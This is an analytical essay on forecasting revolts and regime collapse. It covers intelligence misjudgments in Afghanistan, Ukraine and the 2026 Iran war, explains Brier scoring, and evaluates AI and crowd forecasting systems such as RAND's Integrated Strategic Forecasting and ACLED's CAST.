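The threshold model also applies to soldiers deciding whether to keep fighting. According to a 2023 White House summary, American intelligence agencies thought in early 2021 that the Taliban might capture Kabul within a year or two of a complete American withdrawal. Kabul fell on 15 August 2021, nine days after the first provincial capital and before the withdrawal was complete.

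The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the official American auditor of the war, reviewed the collapse in reports published in 2022 and 2023. He concluded that the most important cause was the decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which President Trump agreed with the Taliban in 2020 and President Biden confirmed in 2021. The decision destroyed the Afghan forces' morale because they had relied on American air strikes, on contractors to maintain their aircraft, and on the Americans to make the Afghan government pay them. The auditor also blamed President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commander and the lack of a national security plan.

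General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told the Senate that the forecast also failed because the Americans had stopped placing advisers inside Afghan units about three years earlier, so they could no longer judge the units' leadership and will. He said they could still count vehicles from space, but a machine could not measure the human heart.

Six months after Kabul fell, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King recalled officials telling the Senate that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, had already told Congress that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this was a bad assessment. In May he added that the intelligence agencies as a whole had never judged that Ukrainians lacked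 the will. The Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, said her analysts were reviewing how they assessed both will and capacity. The review was internal, so outsiders cannot check its findings.

Polls could have helped predict Ukraine's resistance. In February 2022, before the invasion, KIIS found that 58 per cent of Ukrainians were ready to resist a Russian attack and 37 per cent were ready to do so with weapons. In Afghanistan, however, a poll would have been misleading. The Asia Foundation's survey had found little sympathy for the Taliban, yet the army meant to keep them out dissolved.

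Both populations mostly opposed the attacker, so opinion alone could not have distinguished the two cases. But the survey questions differed, and KIIS asked people what they would do, which is closer to measuring a threshold than asking whom they sympathise with. Soldiers' expectations of one another probably mattered as well. An unpaid Afghan soldier who heard that the next outpost had surrendered had less reason to hold his own, whereas Ukrainians could watch videos their president filmed of himself in central Kyiv while volunteers queued for rifles. The threshold model fits both cases, but it is easy to make it fit once the outcomes are known. Ukraine also had a better-supplied army and an enemy that had planned badly.

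### The uprising that Israel expected in Iran

Israeli and American officials disagreed about an uprising before the 2026 war on Iran began. Protests that started in Tehran's bazaar in late December 2025 had reached all 31 provinces by mid-January. RAND's newsletter *Protests in Iran* (2026) reported on 15 January that an estimated 3,000 protesters and nearly 150 government personnel had died. The Intercept later put the month's toll at more than 7,000 protesters. On 13 January, President Trump urged Iranians to keep protesting and promised that help was on its way, according to The Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause*.

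Most of what is public about Israel's expectations comes from a *New York Times* report of 22 March, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen officials, many of them anonymous, and has been summarised by several outlets. *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that David Barnea, then head of the Mossad, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the war that his agency could set off a revolt "within days of the first strikes". Under the plan, the war would open with the killing of Iranian leaders, followed by intelligence operations to encourage an uprising. Barnea had also presented the idea to senior American officials in mid-January, and Netanyahu used it to persuade Trump that the Iranian government could fall.

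Others doubted Mossad's plan for an uprising from the start. Senior American officers warned Trump not to expect street protests during the bombing, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel's Mossad promised it could ignite regime change in Iran, says report*. Analysts in Israeli military intelligence were also sceptical. Ynetnews' *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short* reports that Barnea's predecessor, Yossi Cohen, had considered such a plan and concluded that it was unlikely to work. In a classified report completed about a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American intelligence assessments, judged that even a large-scale American assault would probably not remove Iran's rulers, according to the Daily Herald's *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime*.

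The Mossad may have been more cautious than these accounts suggest. Eyal (2026), in *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran*, reports that on the eve of the war the Mossad told the Israeli security cabinet that regime change would take "one to three years". One minister told him that the ministers had nevertheless understood it would be rapid. The two versions are compatible if Barnea expected a revolt within days and the fall of the government much later. No revolt came within days, but the longer forecast runs until early 2029.

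The two camps could have agreed on how many Iranians hated their government, since the January protests had shown that the number was large. They disagreed about how war would change the danger of protesting. The Mossad hoped that killing leaders, and later bombing police stations and militia checkpoints, would reduce it, while the American officers thought that bombing would increase it. A more accurate measure of discontent would not have settled that disagreement.

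The war began on 28 February, and the first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. No mass uprising followed. By mid-March, Israeli officials were privately telling American diplomats that the regime was "not cracking" and that protesters would "get slaughtered", even as Israel publicly called for a revolt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they'll be 'slaughtered'* quotes the American embassy cable that reported these remarks.

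Later American assessments were no more hopeful. In May, during a ceasefire, an American official told *The Washington Post* that Iran's leaders were increasingly confident they could "sustain domestic repression to check any resistance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By July the fighting had resumed. A new assessment, written mainly by the CIA according to i24NEWS's *US strikes unlikely to change Iran's stance*, emphasised Tehran's staying power and concluded that military action was unlikely to change Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). On 2 September Trump said that Iranians would not rise up because "they're being shot" (Nerozzi, 2026). Three days later Ynetnews (2026) reported that American analysts thought Iran was determined to continue the war.

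A former senior Mossad official quoted in The Yeshiva World's *We Were Stopped Along the Way* (2026) still defends the plan. He blames the American decision to halt the war in April and thinks the regime will collapse eventually. He has a point, because Israel never carried out the whole plan, which included an invasion by Kurdish fighters from Iraq. Trump told the Kurdish leaders to stand down on 7 March. But the official's prediction has no date, so nobody can show that it is wrong, and the revolt was supposed to start early.

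Fear may explain the calm, as Trump and his officials thought. Israel Hayom's *Israeli assessment* (2026), a column by Amit Segal, argued in May that Iranians were angrier than in January but also much more afraid. Segal gives no measurement of either. Opinion may also have changed. The Washington Institute's Holly Dagres writes that some Iranians who had welcomed the attack came to regret it. From outside, it is hard to tell a population that is too frightened to protest from one that has turned against its foreign helpers.

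None of these accounts gives evidence that AI sentiment figures shaped the plan. Nobody has published how much Barnea's forecast relied on the Mossad influence branch's readings of Iranian social networks and polls, or whether software produced any of those readings. The Intercept does report that AI was used to make propaganda videos. It also quotes O., the branch's former head, as saying that "no one actually knows how to overthrow a regime" or what the chances of success are.

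### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting system does not have to turn opinion into action at some assumed rate, because it estimates the probability of the event itself. The usual test of its answers is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose a system makes three forecasts.

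| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government falls | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The ceasefire holds | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The election takes place on time | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The average is 0.31, worse than guessing, because of one confident mistake.

The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 per cent, and says so, can expect a score of 0.16. Saying 5 per cent to please a general worsens the expected score to 0.18, and saying 50 per cent worsens it to 0.25. The officers who reported body counts in Vietnam had no such incentive to be accurate.

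Prediction markets allow a rough check on forecasts about Iran. When the war began, the odds on the betting site Polymarket implied about a 41 per cent chance that the regime would not survive the American operation, judging by figures in Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026). By 8 June they implied 1 per cent. If the bet ended in survival, the opening odds had a squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 10 per cent. One result cannot show that those who doubted a collapse were better forecasters, but an evaluator would begin by scoring forecasts this way.

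### How RAND got to 20 per cent

In May 2026 *The Economist* asked RAND to use its new AI system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, to forecast whether there would be a popular uprising in Iran. The system estimated a 20 per cent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026) reports that this was higher than many experts would have said. The system used no classified intelligence, and nobody at RAND vetted its inputs or its answer, which they would have done for a government client. It draws partly on the pooled opinions of people who are not experts on the subject, according to Naik (2026), in *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*.

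RAND and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, have published a method with the same name. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* combines scenario planning, which helps people imagine possible futures without saying which are likely, with crowd forecasting, which gives probabilities for narrow questions. The method has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the period and who needs the answer.
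2. Write scenarios, break each into the forces that would drive it and the signals that would show it happening, and turn the signals into questions with checkable answers.
3. Arrange the questions in a map and give priority to those whose answers would tell decision-makers most.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and rethink the scenarios when an answer is surprising.
5. Brief the decision-makers and repeat.

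Neither the method nor the two articles shows how the Iranian figure was calculated, but an invented example can show how such a figure might arise. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a mass uprising and, if one happens, a 40 per cent chance that the security forces split and the government falls. That gives a 12 per cent chance that the government falls this way. A possible power struggle within the leadership adds another 8 percentage points, for a total of 20 per cent. If the chance of a split is really 10 per cent, the total falls to 11 per cent. Better data on public anger would improve only the estimate of the chance of an uprising.

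A base rate gives another check. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* quotes a forecaster who starts with how often similar events have happened, then adjusts for the circumstances. The Islamic Republic has lasted 47 years. A standard rule of thumb adds one imaginary collapse and one imaginary survival to that record, which gives a 1 in 49 chance of collapse, or about 2 per cent a year. Raising the odds of collapse from 1:48 to 1:4 requires evidence that is twelve times as likely in a year when the regime falls as in one when it survives. The killing of the supreme leader and a national uprising two months earlier might be that strong. But the American official who spoke in May noted that similar regimes had lasted for years under embargoes and air attack.

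Polymarket's odds of a collapse by the end of 2027 were 13 per cent in early June, down from 55 per cent on the first day of the war. That is lower than RAND's 20 per cent, even though it covers an extra year. RAND also counted the regime's replacement, which may be a broader event, and the two estimates were made a few weeks apart, but a large disagreement probably remains. The National Intelligence Council's "unlikely" is harder to compare. On the American agencies' official scale, the word means a chance of 20 to 45 per cent, so if the Council meant that, RAND's estimate was about as sceptical.

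RAND's question closes on 31 December 2026. The 20 per cent forecast will score 0.04 if the regime survives and 0.64 if it falls, but neither result would show whether 20 per cent was right. If a system made a hundred separate forecasts of 20 per cent, about 20 of the events should happen, though anything from 12 to 28 would be consistent with good forecasting. Regimes fall too rarely for anyone to run that test quickly.

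### Wars under way and wars to come

Forecasters of political violence have more events to learn from. ACLED, a non-profit organisation, employs about 150 researchers to record battles, riots and attacks on civilians around the world. Its model, CAST, uses these records, along with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks, to predict how many such events each area will have up to six months ahead. In one success reported by The Economist, CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions were already fighting, would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023.

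The model's overall record matters more than one exact hit. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, says the model works well where the data are good. She also says the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, which suggests comparing the model with a forecast of no change. That forecast can be hard to beat. Suppose 20 of 100 provinces are violent, and next month one of them calms down and one peaceful province erupts. A forecast of no change will be right about 98 provinces but will miss the only new conflict.

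Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful, including CAST, but only once fighting has begun. He considers all models unreliable at predicting a new conflict. He argues that the data often miss what sets off a crisis, because a change in how people see inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality itself. An AI indicator of opinion might detect such changes, but it would still miss some people and be distorted by fear, as earlier sections described.

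Vendors' figures need the same scrutiny. Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, told Naik that one of its models had correctly predicted six of seven government collapses since October 2023. Naik doesn't report how many false alarms the model raised, and the result is much less impressive if it warned about a hundred countries than if it warned about ten. The company also says that a newer model, trained on data up to 2022, would have given a 66 per cent chance of war in Iran in early January 2026. But it released that model in late May, after the war had broken out.

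### Good averages and rare upheavals

General-purpose AI models have improved quickly as forecasters. ForecastBench, a running comparison that draws on ACLED and other sources, scores them on questions about politics, prices and conflict. In October 2025 the best model's Brier score was 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier contests. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with the best humans on general questions.

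That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machines cannot judge political events, and it gives governments good reason to use such forecasts. But few of the questions in these contests concern the fall of a regime. Suppose one question in 100 does, and the regime falls after a human put the chance at 30 per cent and an AI system put it at 2 per cent. The AI scores 0.47 worse on that question, but its average will still be better if it scored just 0.005 better on each of the others. A minister who consults the system to avoid being surprised would have preferred the human's forecast.

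The invented figures below illustrate the scale of the problem with a year of forecasts for 200 countries and territories, four of which have an upheaval.

| Forecaster | Upheavals given a high chance | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% for everyone | – | – | 0.2500 |
| Says 0% for everyone | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Says 2% for everyone | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Says 30% for ten countries, 0.5% for the rest | 3 of 4 | 7 | 0.0155 |
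| Says 60% for the same ten, 0.5% for the rest | 3 of 4 | 7 | 0.0200 |

A forecaster who always says nothing will happen gets a Brier score of 0.02, which would look excellent beside the figures from ForecastBench. The forecaster who gives ten countries a 30 per cent chance is far more useful but improves on that score by less than 0.005. The one who gives the same ten countries 60 per cent is too confident and scores no better than the one who always says no. The overconfidence deserves its penalty, but a government might still learn more from that forecaster's list than from a forecast of zero for every country.

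An evaluator can deal with much of this by scoring new upheavals separately from ongoing ones, comparing each system with the base rate rather than 50 per cent, and publishing every warning, including those that proved wrong. Even then, at four upheavals a year, it would take a long time to tell a skilled system from a lucky one. Pooling many countries and decades would speed this up, but if a model is tested on past revolutions, its training data may include accounts of them.

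A forecast can also change what it predicts. Scognamillo fears that some governments will respond to a prediction of unrest by cracking down before it starts, whether or not the prediction was sound. In Granovetter's terms, this would raise people's thresholds for joining, and the forecast would look wrong even if it had been right. Publishing a forecast can also endanger people. When the International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency, forecast that 304,362 Somalis would leave their homes between April and June 2026, it published the results in less geographical detail than it had.
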